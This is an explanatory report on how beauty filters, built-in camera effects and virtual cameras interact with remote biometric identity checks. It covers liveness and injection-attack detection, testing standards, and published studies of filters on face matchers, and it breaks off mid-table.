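# Beauty filters and other image enhancement in biometric identity checks: the security consequences

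## How does an automated identity check work, and where can enhancement enter it?

Biometric verification automatically compares a person's face, voice or other physical trait with an earlier record to decide whether the person is who they claim to be. Banks, border agencies and phone makers use it alongside passwords, documents and human inspectors. Enhancement is any processing meant to make a picture or sound more pleasant or clearer for people, such as skin smoothing, face reshaping, background blur or noise removal. Phones, video-call programs and photo studios apply it routinely, often without the person in the picture asking for it. The two technologies now share cameras, microphones and photographs, so enhanced pictures are sometimes used to verify identity.

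When someone opens a bank account from home, the bank's app may ask them to scan their passport and then take a selfie. Software uses these to check whether the face in the selfie belongs to the passport's holder and whether a live person is in front of the phone. Whether a filter affects either check depends on where in the process it is applied.

### From the camera to the decision

The check compares the selfie with a reference photograph, such as the one stored in a passport chip. The stored picture is often small. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a specialist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the picture in electronic passports of 2004 to 2016 at about 0.3 megapixels. Some apps instead photograph the printed page and cut the face out of it, and this step can fail. The US Department of Homeland Security tested how well 16 commercial systems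 matched a selfie to an identity document, using 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five met all the department's goals, and ten cleared its lower minimum thresholds. Some of the others had trouble cropping and extracting the face from the document, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

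The user then takes a selfie, and the phone's own software turns the camera sensor's raw readings into a picture. It corrects colour, reduces grain, sharpens edges and on some devices smooths skin before the bank's app receives anything. In an earlier Homeland Security test of liveness checks, error rates varied significantly from one smartphone to another, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Phones differ in lenses and sensors as well as in processing, so that result alone doesn't show which of them was responsible.

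The app sends the picture, or a short video, to the bank's server, usually in compressed form. The server normally starts with the liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera. Technical standards call this presentation attack detection. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Virtual camera detection* that this check comes first because the system should compare only a genuine sample with the one in its database.

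If the selfie passes, software finds the face, aligns it and feeds it to a neural network, which reduces it to a list of numbers known as a template or embedding. The software does the same with the reference photograph. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. The matcher then compares the two lists and returns a similarity score.

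These scores have no common scale. In an example from Grother's talk, three algorithms compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm from another company gave it 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. A 2014 algorithm gave it 0.562, which is higher than 0.4118, but failed to match the pair. A score can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores the same matcher gives to other pairs, so the system's owner has to choose a threshold. If the woman's score reaches it, the software treats the selfie and the passport as showing the same person, and the bank opens the account or moves on to its other checks.

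### Where an attacker can interfere

In 2001 Nalini Ratha and colleagues published a model of such a system that security researchers still build on. It describes a chain of components joined by communication channels, with eight points where someone could attack. *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification* (2021) separates the sensor from the other seven points, which lie inside the digital system. At those seven, an attacker can replace the software that extracts the features or the software that compares them, alter the database, or tamper with one of four channels.

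The number of points varies between sources. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), an IBM report that Ratha co-wrote, lists eleven because it treats enrolment, the process that creates the stored record, in more detail. An international standard on attack detection lists nine. All these versions agree on the two points that matter most for a selfie, which are the sensor (point 1) and the channel that carries the sensor's data onward (point 2).

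A presentation attack happens at point 1, where the attacker shows the sensor something false, such as a printed photo, a replayed video or a mask. The attacker needs no specific knowledge of the system. Digital signatures and watermarks offer no protection, because the scene is already false before the phone creates any digital data.

An injection attack happens at point 2. The attacker feeds false data into the system after the sensor, bypassing the camera. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft of an international standard, limits the term to cases where the data is replaced before the software extracts features from the sample. The usual example is a virtual camera, a program that other programs treat as a camera but whose video is supplied or altered by software. NIST's *Glossary* has a broader definition that also includes a forged image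 of an identity document, or a morph (one face picture blended from two or more people), if the attacker feeds it into the process.

The defence depends on whether a fake is shown to the camera or injected as video without passing through it. A liveness check that reliably recognises masks and screens may have little evidence that a convincing injected video is fake, because no mask or screen is involved. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) state that liveness checks provide some protection, since injected video must still pass them, but are not sufficient in every case. The matcher provides no protection against injection because it compares whatever image it receives.

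### What moving the threshold does

The matcher can make two kinds of error. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise that two images show the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that score below the threshold. In a false match, it accepts images of two different people as the same person. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that reach the threshold. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

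NIST's guidelines, which set rules for online identity services used by US federal agencies, allow at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons and one false non-match in 100. Suppose that 10,000 honest customers and 100 attackers apply to the bank, and that its matcher only just meets both limits. On average, it rejects 100 of the honest customers. If each attacker shows his own face beside a stolen passport, an average of 100 × 1/10,000, or 0.01, get through, which is one success in every hundred such groups of attackers.

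The bank could set a stricter threshold. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covers a NIST test in which an algorithm that ranked 112th in its best category, among more than 350 submissions, rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through one false match in a million. At those rates, the bank would reject 108 genuine customers and accept almost no strangers. However, the test compared photographs taken at borders, and matching a selfie to an old passport picture is likely to be harder.

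But those 100 attackers made almost no effort to deceive the system. The false match rate measures resistance to such "zero-effort" attackers (Adler 2007, where it is called the false accept rate). A prepared attacker plays a video of the passport's rightful holder, and the matcher gives it a high score because it shows the right face. Raising the threshold stops few of these attackers and turns away more honest customers, so the liveness check has to stop them. For remote checks, NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks end in acceptance, which means no more than six of the 100.

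The liveness check has its own two error rates. The missed-attack rate (APCER in the standards) is the share of attacks that a detector accepts as genuine. The false-alarm rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that it rejects as attacks. Suppose the detector gives every session a suspicion score and flags those above a limit. The figures below are invented and come from a simple model in which the scores of honest applicants and attackers form two overlapping bell curves.

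| Setting of the limit | Honest applicants flagged, of 10,000 | Attackers missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 40 | 20 |
| Moderate | 210 | 7 |
| Balanced | 400 | 4 |
| Strict | 740 | 2 |

At the balanced setting both rates are 4%. This is the equal error rate (EER), the value at which the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are the same. Researchers often quote it because it sums up a detector in one number, but it doesn't reflect how far honest applicants outnumber attackers. Of the 496 alarms at this setting, 400 concern honest people. Most banks surely have fewer than one attacker per hundred applicants, so an even larger share of their alarms would concern honest people.

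Another common summary is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. The detector in the table has an AUC of 0.993. The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds, so it doesn't give the error rates a particular bank will see at the threshold it uses.

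### Three places where enhancement can enter

Enhancement can first enter before the applicant submits the reference photograph. Some countries let people supply their own passport pictures, and Grother describes one such route, in which the applicant mails a printed photograph and the passport office scans and examines it. If a studio has retouched the picture as a courtesy, the office stores a slightly altered face, and every later check compares the applicant with it for as long as the passport is valid. An applicant can also exploit this opening deliberately by submitting a morph. Bolle and colleagues argued in 2002 that enrolment needs more security than the daily checks that depend on it and is best done under trusted supervision, since a system is only as secure as its enrolment database.

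Enhancement can also enter between the sensor and the verifying program. In the bank example, it could come from the phone's own processing, effects built into the device, or any program that alters the video on its way to the app. Injection attacks happen in the same part of the chain. The ISO/IEC draft defines injection in general as modifying a data flow by changing its source or overwriting its data, which arguably includes applying a beauty filter to live video. An injection attack also involves an intent to interfere with the biometric system, but software can't observe intent. NIST's guidelines tell identity services to look for signs of modification in all submitted media and to take measures such as detecting virtual cameras, and an honest customer using a filter could plausibly trigger either control.

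Enhancement can also enter at a third point, during storage or transmission. A messaging service may shrink a photograph, a server may recompress or sharpen it, or a call system may remove background noise from a voice. Usually nobody does this with the identity check in mind. Sometimes, however, the verifying system does the processing itself. Bolle and colleagues listed enhancement among the remedies a system might apply to a poor-quality sample. Because this processing is meant to improve matching rather than to please a viewer, its designers can at least test its effect on the match scores.

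### Why a harmless change for people can matter to software

A friend who looks at the woman's selfie recognises her from familiarity and context, and hardly notices that her skin is smoother than usual. The matcher uses only the numbers its network extracts, and a liveness detector checks for evidence that a live person was there, which may lie in details no viewer cares about. A change that people can't see can therefore affect a score, while one that looks drastic to them may barely affect it.

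Grother's slides show how differently algorithms and people can perform at comparing faces, although none of these examples involves a beauty filter. He placed a 2004 portrait of himself among those of 12 million other people and searched with later and earlier pictures, including a full profile and one in shadow. Current algorithms ranked the right portrait first with a high score, a task no human could attempt. But when he compared a 32-by-24-pixel picture with a larger one of a different person, the matcher gave a high similarity score where a human examiner would have found the smaller picture too blurred to judge.

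He explains such results with the idea of a "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, expression, blur, resolution, compression and distortion within which face recognition works as expected. Outside that range, both false non-matches and false matches can become more frequent, as they do when a head turns away from the camera. His conditions for a face search that always succeeds include a recent leading algorithm and an unmanipulated image. He does not say how much manipulation is too much, which only measurements with actual filters can determine.

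### Rejected customers, accepted attackers, weaker detectors

Enhancement can harm the bank's check in three ways, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Honest people may be rejected. A filter that reshapes the woman's jaw could pull her score below the matcher's threshold, or make her video look tampered with. She will notice at once and complain, so the bank has a fair chance of learning about the problem. NIST's guidelines require one fixed threshold for everybody, so the bank can't adjust it for her. They also allow no demographic group an error rate more than 25% worse than that of the whole population, so a filter popular mainly with one age group or one sex could make a compliant system noncompliant.

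Image processing may cause the check to accept attackers. It could push the matcher's similarity score for two different people above the threshold, or make an attack look more like a genuine session to the liveness check. Nobody complains when a fraudulent account opens, so the bank may learn of it months later or never. A study that reports only how many genuine users still match after filtering does not measure this risk.

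Enhancement also makes detectors less informative when it brings the scores of honest people and attackers closer together, perhaps because both groups send smoothed video. A bank can correct for a simple shift in scores by moving its threshold, but no threshold can make up for scores that overlap more. Suppose, in the invented example, that enhancement raises the detector's equal error rate from 4% to 10%. To still miss only seven attackers in 100, the bank would have to flag about 1,400 honest applicants instead of 210. If it flagged no more than about 400 of them, about 20 attackers would get through instead of four. The AUC would fall from 0.993 to 0.965, which would look trivial in a table of results.

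## How does filtered video reach an identity check, and how do fraudsters use the same route?

The device's own software or a separate program the user has installed can enhance video between the camera and the bank's program. Either way, the bank receives video that resembles ordinary camera output. How much the bank can learn about the processing depends on who built the software that did it.

### Effects built into the device

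Windows Studio Effects is Microsoft's set of camera and microphone effects for Windows 11 computers with a neural processing unit, a chip designed to run AI models. Microsoft's *Windows Studio Effects Overview* lists background blur, automatic framing that keeps a moving person centred, and a light that brightens a poorly lit face. The eye contact effect shifts the user's gaze so that someone reading from the screen seems to look into the camera. Other filters turn the whole picture into an illustration, an animation or a watercolour. The list does not include skin smoothing or face reshaping, but the effects may still change the eyes or lighting of the face that an identity check receives.

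Windows adds the effects as the last step of the camera's own processing and presents the result to other programs as a single camera. Once the user switches an effect on, every program that uses the camera receives the altered video by default, even if its developers know nothing about the effect. Someone who turned on the eye contact effect for work calls will probably still have it on when she opens a bank account months later.

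Microsoft lets any Windows program, including a bank's, check which effects the camera supports and read their current state. The program can switch the effects off for its own session, including when the camera starts, but it can't change the user's default setting. Computer makers can also add their own processing beneath Microsoft's, with separate controls that the bank's program would have to know about. Microsoft's guidance covers programs written for Windows, whereas a check that runs in a web page can use only the controls that the browser passes on.

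Apple introduced its own system-wide effects in 2021 and told developers that they would work in their apps without code changes. Center Stage crops and re-centres the picture as a person moves, and Portrait blurs the background as a wide-aperture lens does. Studio Light, added later, dims the background and brightens the face, according to Apple's *Use video effects and mic modes during video calls on Mac*.

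On a Mac, any program can receive video with Portrait blur if the user has switched the effect on. On iPhones and iPads, Apple makes the effect available by default only to apps that handle internet calls, and developers of other apps must opt in. A bank's iPhone app would normally receive video without the blur, unless the bank has opted in or built video calling into the app.

Apple gives apps less control than Microsoft does. An app can detect that Portrait is active but can't turn it off. It can only open the system's settings panel and ask the user to turn it off. Apple's microphone modes, one of which isolates the voice from background noise, work the same way, so a bank that verifies customers by voice could detect this mode but couldn't disable it. Center Stage is an exception, since an app can take control of it and switch it off.

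In *Control system video effects support for CMIO extension*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer posting as atbf asked how to keep the system's video effects out of the video from their company's own virtual camera. An Apple engineer replied that Apple considers switching the effects on "a user decision, not an app decision". The engineer added that the effects don't work on compressed video or above a certain picture size, which gives developers an indirect way to avoid them.

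| Source of the processing | Which programs receive it | Can the program tell? | Can the program switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Studio Effects | Any program that uses the camera | Yes | Yes, for its own session |
| Apple Portrait on a Mac | Any program that uses the camera | Yes | No, but it can ask the user |
| Apple Portrait on an iPhone or iPad | Calling apps, and apps that opt in | Yes | No, but it can ask the user |
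| Apple Center Stage | Any program that uses a supported camera | Yes | Yes |
| Filter program with a virtual camera | Any program in which the user selects the virtual camera | Not reliably | No |

Android phones are harder to describe in one row because manufacturers build their own beauty modes, which vary by model. A bank's app may be able to avoid some of this processing. According to ISO/IEC's draft standard on injection attacks, the developer of a mobile app can have access to raw images that the phone's image processor has not yet altered. The developer also has more control over a phone's camera from an app than over a webcam from a web page. A bank that used raw images would have to correct colour and noise itself.

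### Filter programs that act as a camera

A filter program on a computer typically takes video from the real camera, alters it and offers the result to other programs as an additional camera. The user picks this virtual camera from a list. The program's maker does not have to report what the program has changed, or provide status settings like those Microsoft and Apple offer for their own effects.

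A virtual camera often can't be recognised by its name, though that is the obvious thing to check. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues at the identity company Verigram collected 2,812 sessions that they classed as virtual-camera attacks, and only 734 of them showed a recognisable program name. In the rest, the name was missing, or someone had replaced it with a custom one or an ordinary description such as "front". The researchers judged the name too unreliable to use in their detector.

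People use virtual cameras for many honest purposes, such as smoothing their skin, replacing a messy room or combining several pictures in a broadcast. Some programs use them to let a phone serve as a computer's webcam. Video can also go through several layers of processing. The developer who wrote to Apple complained that in video-call software every party can add its own effects, and that most do so unless the user opts out. A customer may not know which programs have altered her picture.

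### Why the same route attracts fraudsters

Kurmankhojayev and colleagues describe two ways an impostor can use a virtual camera. He can supply an existing picture or video of the victim, or he can sit in front of a real camera while software replaces his face with the victim's as he moves. The second method produces a deepfake, a realistic video or recording that AI has generated or altered.

In both the second arrangement and a beauty filter, a real camera films a real person, software alters the face, and a virtual camera passes on the altered video. A bank that detects the virtual camera knows only that software supplied the video. It needs other evidence to tell whether the software smoothed the customer's face or swapped it for somebody else's. ISO/IEC's draft defines a modified biometric sample by the attacker's aim of impersonating a victim or hiding his own features, and the source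 of the video doesn't reveal that aim. The underlying problem, according to the draft, is that an application can't be sure its data comes from a trusted camera. Defences against the injection itself therefore usually rely on cryptography.

According to Carta (2025) in *Injection attack*, injecting a fake video appeals to fraudsters because it avoids two problems with showing the video to a camera on a screen. The picture loses quality, and leading liveness checks easily recognise screens. Carta edited the European specification on injection attacks and directs a laboratory that tests for them.

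Injection attacks are also easier to carry out at scale than presentation attacks, which experts at the European Association for Biometrics describe as mostly manual and small in scale, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Once an attacker can push false data into a system, he can repeat the process many times. But he needs partial control of the device, so these attacks mostly happen where nobody supervises it, as in many identity checks done at home. A virtual camera is also harder to install on a phone than on a computer, according to the ISO/IEC draft.

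It is hard to say how common the attacks are. Carta's talk cites estimates that injection attacks rose by 200% in 2023, according to the research firm Gartner, and by 783% in 2024, according to iProov, a company that sells liveness checks. Neither estimate comes with a starting number of attacks, and a rise in attempts doesn't show how many succeeded. In a market report aimed at buyers of detection products, Biometric Update and Goode Intelligence forecast more than four billion such attacks by 2028.

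In Hong Kong, fraudsters used deepfakes of colleagues on a video call to persuade an employee to transfer about $25 million. David Yambay of the testing laboratory iBeta calls the case a turning point in how seriously organisations took the threat of fake video, in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post. The case shows that altered video can deceive a person who expects to see familiar faces, but it involved no automated identity check, so it doesn't show how often such video passes a matcher and a liveness check.

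### Detecting a virtual camera

A bank can try to detect the virtual camera itself, whatever the picture shows. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues published one of the few detailed studies of this approach in December 2025. Their web application sends the camera a series of requests and records how it responds. They trained a machine-learning model on the responses to distinguish physical cameras from virtual ones. The model uses no image data, so it cannot distinguish a smoothed face from a swapped one.

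The researchers used 32,812 browser sessions, 30,000 genuine and 2,812 attacks. They set aside a fifth for testing and compared two models and their combination. All three had an AUC above 0.9.

The error rates at fixed thresholds are much less impressive. The last column of the table shows what they would produce in the earlier example of 10,000 honest customers and 100 attackers if every attacker used a virtual camera.

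| Attacks missed | Genuine sessions rejected | Result for 10,000 honest customers and 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 1,460 honest customers rejected, 10 attackers missed |
| 1% | 68.3% | 6,830 honest customers rejected, 1 attacker missed |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 9,170 honest customers rejected, almost no attackers missed |

Even at the most lenient of the three settings, the model rejected about one genuine session in seven. This conflicts with the study's discussion, where the researchers credit the model with a "low false positive rate" and suggest that it could screen sessions without much effect on users. They acknowledge that the strictest setting is practically unusable. They also report that training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, but give no figures.

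The results at the strict settings are also based on little data. A fifth of the 2,812 attacks is about 562, so a 1% miss rate means five or six missed sessions and a 0.1% rate means less than one. A few unusually convincing attacks could therefore account for much of the 68.3% and 91.7% figures.

Attacks made up 225 of the 234 sessions on Linux computers but only 1,066 of the 24,135 on Android phones. The researchers give no separate error rates for each type of device and leave evaluation on mobile devices to future work, so a bank whose customers mostly use phones can't tell from the overall figures how well the detector would work for them.

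They recommend virtual-camera detection as one layer among several, with a lenient threshold, so that other checks can catch what it misses. Layering helps against attackers, but the false alarms add up. Suppose the bank combines the lenient setting with the balanced liveness detector from the earlier invented example, which flagged 4% of honest applicants, and rejects anyone either one flags. If the two err independently, the bank turns away 18% of honest applicants.

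### The honest customer with a virtual camera

The study sorts sessions into three categories: legitimate sessions, in which a physical camera films the user and sends the video to the check; virtual-camera attacks with still images or synthetic video; and virtual-camera attacks with live face swapping. A woman who uses a filter program to smooth her skin and sends the result through a virtual camera fits none of these categories, and the researchers do not discuss her case. Their discussion of the harm that false alarms do to users covers only people with ordinary cameras whom the model has misclassified.

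A detector that flags this woman has worked as designed, so the published false-alarm rate doesn't include people like her. Suppose that 300 of the bank's 10,000 honest customers use a virtual camera. At the lenient setting, the detector would flag about 270 of them and 1,416 of the other 9,700. That makes 1,686 honest people, compared with 1,460 if none of them used a virtual camera. Even a perfect detector would flag all 300 and at most 100 attackers, so at least three in four of its alarms would be for honest people.

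The figure of 300 is invented, and the true share probably differs a lot between services. It is likely to be higher among people who use a computer and spend their working day on video calls. It would also include people who have no interest in looking better. For example, one of the four programs named most often in the study's attack sessions turns a phone into a computer's webcam, and a customer with a desktop computer may have no other camera.

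A bank that blocks virtual cameras can still accept altered video. Windows presents its built-in effects as part of the real camera, and Kurmankhojayev and colleagues didn't test how their model classifies such a device. If the model classifies it as a physical camera, the bank would accept video in which Windows has redirected the customer's eyes, but reject video in which a filter program has lightly smoothed her skin. The decision would depend on which software altered the picture, which is a poor measure of how much the face has changed.

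A bank can limit the inconvenience to honest customers by asking for another attempt when it detects a virtual camera. Most of them could then select their real camera, provided that the bank explains what is wrong. The researchers expect that repeated refusals would frustrate people and create more work for support staff. An impostor who depends on the virtual camera would have to find another method. The bank would still need an alternative for customers with no other camera, such as finishing the check on a phone.

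### Evidence from the phone's movement

Banks can also look for evidence outside the picture. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a phone's movements during a selfie help to show that someone is really holding it and taking the picture. A beauty filter doesn't affect those movements, so in principle this evidence could help an honest person using a filter to pass where a check of the picture might flag her. The researchers did not test filters.

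The researchers recorded 375 genuine selfie captures by 30 volunteers with a modified version of a commercial identity app. They trained the detectors only on genuine recordings, to recognise anything unusual, and tested them on three kinds of simulated attack. In 6 recordings, the phone stood on a table or mount and filmed a face on another screen. In 11, someone held the phone in front of such a screen. For the other 18, the researchers took genuine recordings and shifted the time of the selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds, to imitate video that is out of sync with the phone. None of the tests used real injected video.

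One detector accepted 43.8% of the simulated attacks and rejected no genuine recordings. Another accepted 32.0% of the attacks and rejected 2.37% of the genuine recordings. Both caught all six attacks with a stationary phone. The second detector missed two of the eleven handheld attacks and 14 of the 18 time-shifted ones, because the movement in those attacks was real.

The overall figures average the three types of attack with equal weight. If every recording counts equally, the second detector missed 16 of 35, or 46%, and the first missed about 55%. Neither number reliably predicts the miss rate in a real service, where the mix of attacks would be different. The perfect result for stationary phones is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a detector that missed 30% of such attacks would still have a 12% chance of catching six out of six.

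The volunteers were all seated and used the same phone model in a single session each, so the results may not apply to someone who takes a selfie while walking or uses a different phone. The researchers also excluded attacks that use fake video but leave the phone's real movement data intact, which they say movement alone can't stop. They suggest using movement only as supporting evidence, so that a suspicious result could lead to a further check but a good one could never overrule a failed face match.

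The same recordings also helped show who was holding the phone. The best method reached an equal error rate of 1.07% when it compared people on one device in one session. At a threshold fixed in advance, however, it accepted 7% of impostors, who were other volunteers not trying to imitate anyone.

### How laboratories test resistance to injection

Until recently each laboratory had to devise its own injection tests, which made the results hard to compare. In November 2024 the European standards committee CEN published a common method as a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. It covers only injection attacks, while a separate international standard covers tests with masks, printed photos and screens. CEN/TS 18099 also excludes the assessment of cryptographic protection. The specification also requires laboratories to test whether the system accepts legitimate users.

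The three levels are Basic, Substantial and High. Under the ISO/IEC draft, which is based on the European text, developers may assess their own product at the Basic level, or a laboratory may spend two or three days on it, and nobody has to attempt an injection. At the draft's Substantial level, the laboratory tries at least ten kinds of fake and two methods of injection over 25 working days. At its High level, the laboratory tries at least 15 kinds of fake and three methods over at least 30 days. Ingenium Biometrics Laboratories' *FaceTec Ingenium Level 5 Pass Letter* gives the same minimum numbers of fakes and methods, and 30 days, for the European High level.

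Evaluators look for an attack that works and check that they can repeat it, rather than measuring a missed-attack rate. They give the attack points for the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge it required, so an easy attack has a low total. Under the ISO/IEC draft, the system fails if a repeatable attack rated at or below the level of the test succeeds. If a more demanding attack succeeds, the system can still pass, and the laboratory treats the weakness as a residual risk. A system can therefore pass at the Substantial level despite a known attack that a skilled team could carry out. Carta, who helped to write the method, told specialists in 2025 that no system is invulnerable.

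The draft also limits how many honest users a system may turn away. The laboratory must run at least 300 legitimate transactions, and ISO/IEC recommends a false-alarm rate of no more than 15%. At its lenient setting, the virtual-camera detector has a false-alarm rate of 14.6%, just within that limit, but it misses one attack in ten and would probably fail the attack-detection half of the test if it were the only defence. At its stricter settings, its false-alarm rate would far exceed the limit.

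The draft requires the laboratory to use a representative set of honest people for these transactions. Its rules for this part don't mention beauty filters, built-in effects or virtual cameras, so a laboratory could run all 300 sessions with plain cameras and report a low false-alarm rate. The draft also requires systems to have measures against virtual cameras. A product could meet both requirements and still reject every customer who uses a filter program.

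A published result can also cover less than it appears to. Ingenium spent 40 days on iProov's product at the High level without finding a working injection method, according to Biometric Update's *iProov becomes first vendor to achieve Ingenium Level 4*, which reports a company announcement. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a laboratory that can't inject anything doesn't have to prepare fakes. Such a result is therefore good evidence that the system is hard to inject into, but not evidence about whether it would recognise a fake that arrived some other way. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* puts the product's false-rejection rate in the test at 1.3%.

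National bodies publish the specification under their own dates, so editions of the same text can carry different years. The German edition of the 2024 text is dated February 2025. The Swedish standards institute approved a 2026 edition on 16 February of that year. It has the same title, scope and length (37 pages) as the 2024 text, so it is apparently Sweden's adoption of that text and not a revision. CEN approved the specification provisionally for three years. After two years, around the end of 2026, CEN is due to ask its members whether to turn it into a full European standard.

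The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is further behind. A group of cybersecurity and biometrics specialists began work in January 2025, and the first draft followed in April. In mid-2026, ISO/IEC still listed it as a working draft. Experts were discussing a minimum list of injection methods that every laboratory would recognise, and iBeta expected publication in 2027. Yambay says the drafters want to clarify unclear points in the European text and make the evaluation more rigorous. ISO/IEC has also registered a separate project on how to measure the detection of biometric deepfakes, which concerns the content of the fake rather than how it enters the system.

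## Do beauty filters and retouching make face matching less reliable?

A filtered selfie that passes the camera checks must still match the customer's passport photograph. Since at least 2013, researchers have tested face matchers on altered images, from studio retouching to cartoon dog noses. Light filters have little effect on recent matchers, but strong reshaping or covered eyes can make them reject many genuine users. Almost all of the experiments measured how often a matcher fails to recognise the right person, and very few tested whether filters help the wrong person pass.

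### Retouched photographs and older matchers

Ferrara, Franco and colleagues (2013) studied the photographs that people submit for electronic identity documents (*On the Impact of Alterations on Face Photo Recognition Accuracy*). Scanners and printers can alter these photographs by accident, and people also alter them deliberately to look more attractive. The best algorithms of the time worked on some alterations but lost significant accuracy on others, so the researchers called for ways to detect altered photographs. According to Hedman, Skepetzis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effect of Selfie Beautification Filters on Face Detection and Recognition*, the 2013 study stretched and distorted faces, simulated wrinkle removal and fuller lips, and then tested two commercial matchers and a research algorithm. The matchers handled limited changes but performed poorly on heavy ones.

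In a 2016 chapter, *On the Effects of Image Alterations on Face Recognition Accuracy*, Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni warned that altered images can severely reduce matching accuracy when an office creates the stored record from a printed photograph instead of taking a live picture.

In *Detecting Facial Retouching Using Supervised Deep Learning*, Bharati, Singh and colleagues (2016) measured how commercial retouching software affects face matching. They warn that studio-retouched portraits end up in passports where offices don't strictly follow the ISO standards. They tested OpenBR, a free open-source matcher, and a commercial matcher that had done well in NIST's evaluations. They counted how often each matcher ranked the right person first when searching a whole collection. A bank's check compares only two pictures, so the results don't carry over directly.

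One study used 165 celebrities who had both an original photograph and a retouched version of it online. The face matcher OpenBR identified 88.7% of the retouched pictures, and a commercial matcher identified 92.5%. Both scored 100% on the originals, so the retouching caused the whole loss.

A larger experiment used eight photographs of each of 325 people. The researchers left one photograph per person untouched as the reference and retouched the other seven, each with a different preset of the program. The table shows how often each matcher ranked the right person first for four of the presets.

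| Preset | OpenBR, untouched | OpenBR, retouched | Commercial, untouched | Commercial, retouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 96.0% | 93.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 89.9% | 74.4% | 99.7% | 98.2% |
| 6 | 83.1% | 60.9% | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| 7 | 80.9% | 55.1% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

The commercial matcher's accuracy never fell by more than four percentage points, while OpenBR's fell by up to 26. OpenBR was also much less reliable on the untouched photographs.

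Bharati and colleagues describe preset 1 in their text as only blush and minor skin-tone corrections, but their list of its settings also includes wider eyes, a smaller nose and a resculpted jaw or forehead. It is therefore unclear whether the commercial matcher's perfect resistance to preset 1 is evidence about skin changes alone.

### Social media filters and newer matchers

Hedman and colleagues tested social media selfie filters on 4,324 photographs of 158 celebrities. They recreated nine popular Instagram filters, which mostly change contrast and lighting. They also added objects to the faces: a dog's nose, clear glasses, and two kinds of sunglasses. In the verification tests, they left each person's first picture unfiltered and applied the filter to the later ones, much as when a customer sends a filtered selfie to a bank that holds an unfiltered reference.

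The table gives the share of pictures in which the software found exactly one face, and the equal error rates of a smaller and a deeper neural network.

| Filter | Face found | Error, smaller network | Error, deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Instagram colour and lighting | 98.9% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Dog nose | 97.8% | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Clear glasses | 84.8% | 8.2% | 2.8% |
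| Sunglasses, slightly see-through | 89.1% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| Sunglasses, opaque | 88.5% | 14.4% | 5.0% |

The deeper network did much better throughout, although opaque sunglasses still multiplied its error rate by about seven. It was also trained on more photographs, so its depth may not be the only reason. The error rates leave out every picture in which the software failed to find a single face. With clear glasses, this excluded about 15% of pictures, and in a real check those users would have failed before matching began. Hedman and colleagues suspect that the false glasses interfered with face detection when people already wore real ones.

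Riccio, Psomas and colleagues (2022), in *OpenFilter*, applied eight popular Instagram beauty filters to more than 13,000 photographs of public figures. The filters smooth the skin, narrow the nose and enlarge the lips without covering the face. Three matchers that were then leading research models correctly judged whether two unfiltered photographs showed the same person about 99.8% of the time. Their accuracy stayed above 98% with seven of the filters and fell to about 96% with the eighth, which also strongly changes contrast, hue and exposure.

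Riccio and colleagues conclude that beauty filters generally don't affect the performance of face matchers. But the drop in accuracy from 99.8% to 96%, though it looks small, means the matchers made roughly 19 times as many mistakes.

### The three-platform study

In *Facial Biometrics in the Social Media Era* (January 2025), Mirabet-Herranz, Galdi and Dugelay compared popular Instagram, Snapchat and TikTok filters whose changes to the face a viewer may not notice. They tested eight of these filters on two versions of the face matcher ArcFace and on a later matcher, MagFace. To separate the effect of a filter from the effect of the platform, which compresses and resizes whatever people post, they also uploaded unfiltered pictures to each platform and downloaded them again.

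The researchers compared 3,000 pairs of photographs showing the same person and 3,000 showing different people, and appear to have filtered both pictures in each pair. The photographs come from a collection that pairs pictures of people at different ages, so the matchers made many errors even without filters. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each matcher rejected when the researchers set its threshold to accept one in 1,000 pairs showing different people.

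| Pictures | ArcFace, smaller | ArcFace, larger | MagFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.6% | 22.0% | 40.6% |
| Uploaded without a filter, three platforms | 22.0–24.4% | 19.9–24.5% | 34.1–41.3% |
| Thinner Face (Instagram) | 24.7% | 30.1% | 43.4% |
| Relax! You Pretty! (Instagram) | 23.0% | 25.4% | 34.5% |
| Glam Grain (Instagram) | 32.5% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Belle (TikTok) | 18.3% | 17.7% | 44.5% |
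| Spring Glow (TikTok) | 23.0% | 21.0% | 46.7% |

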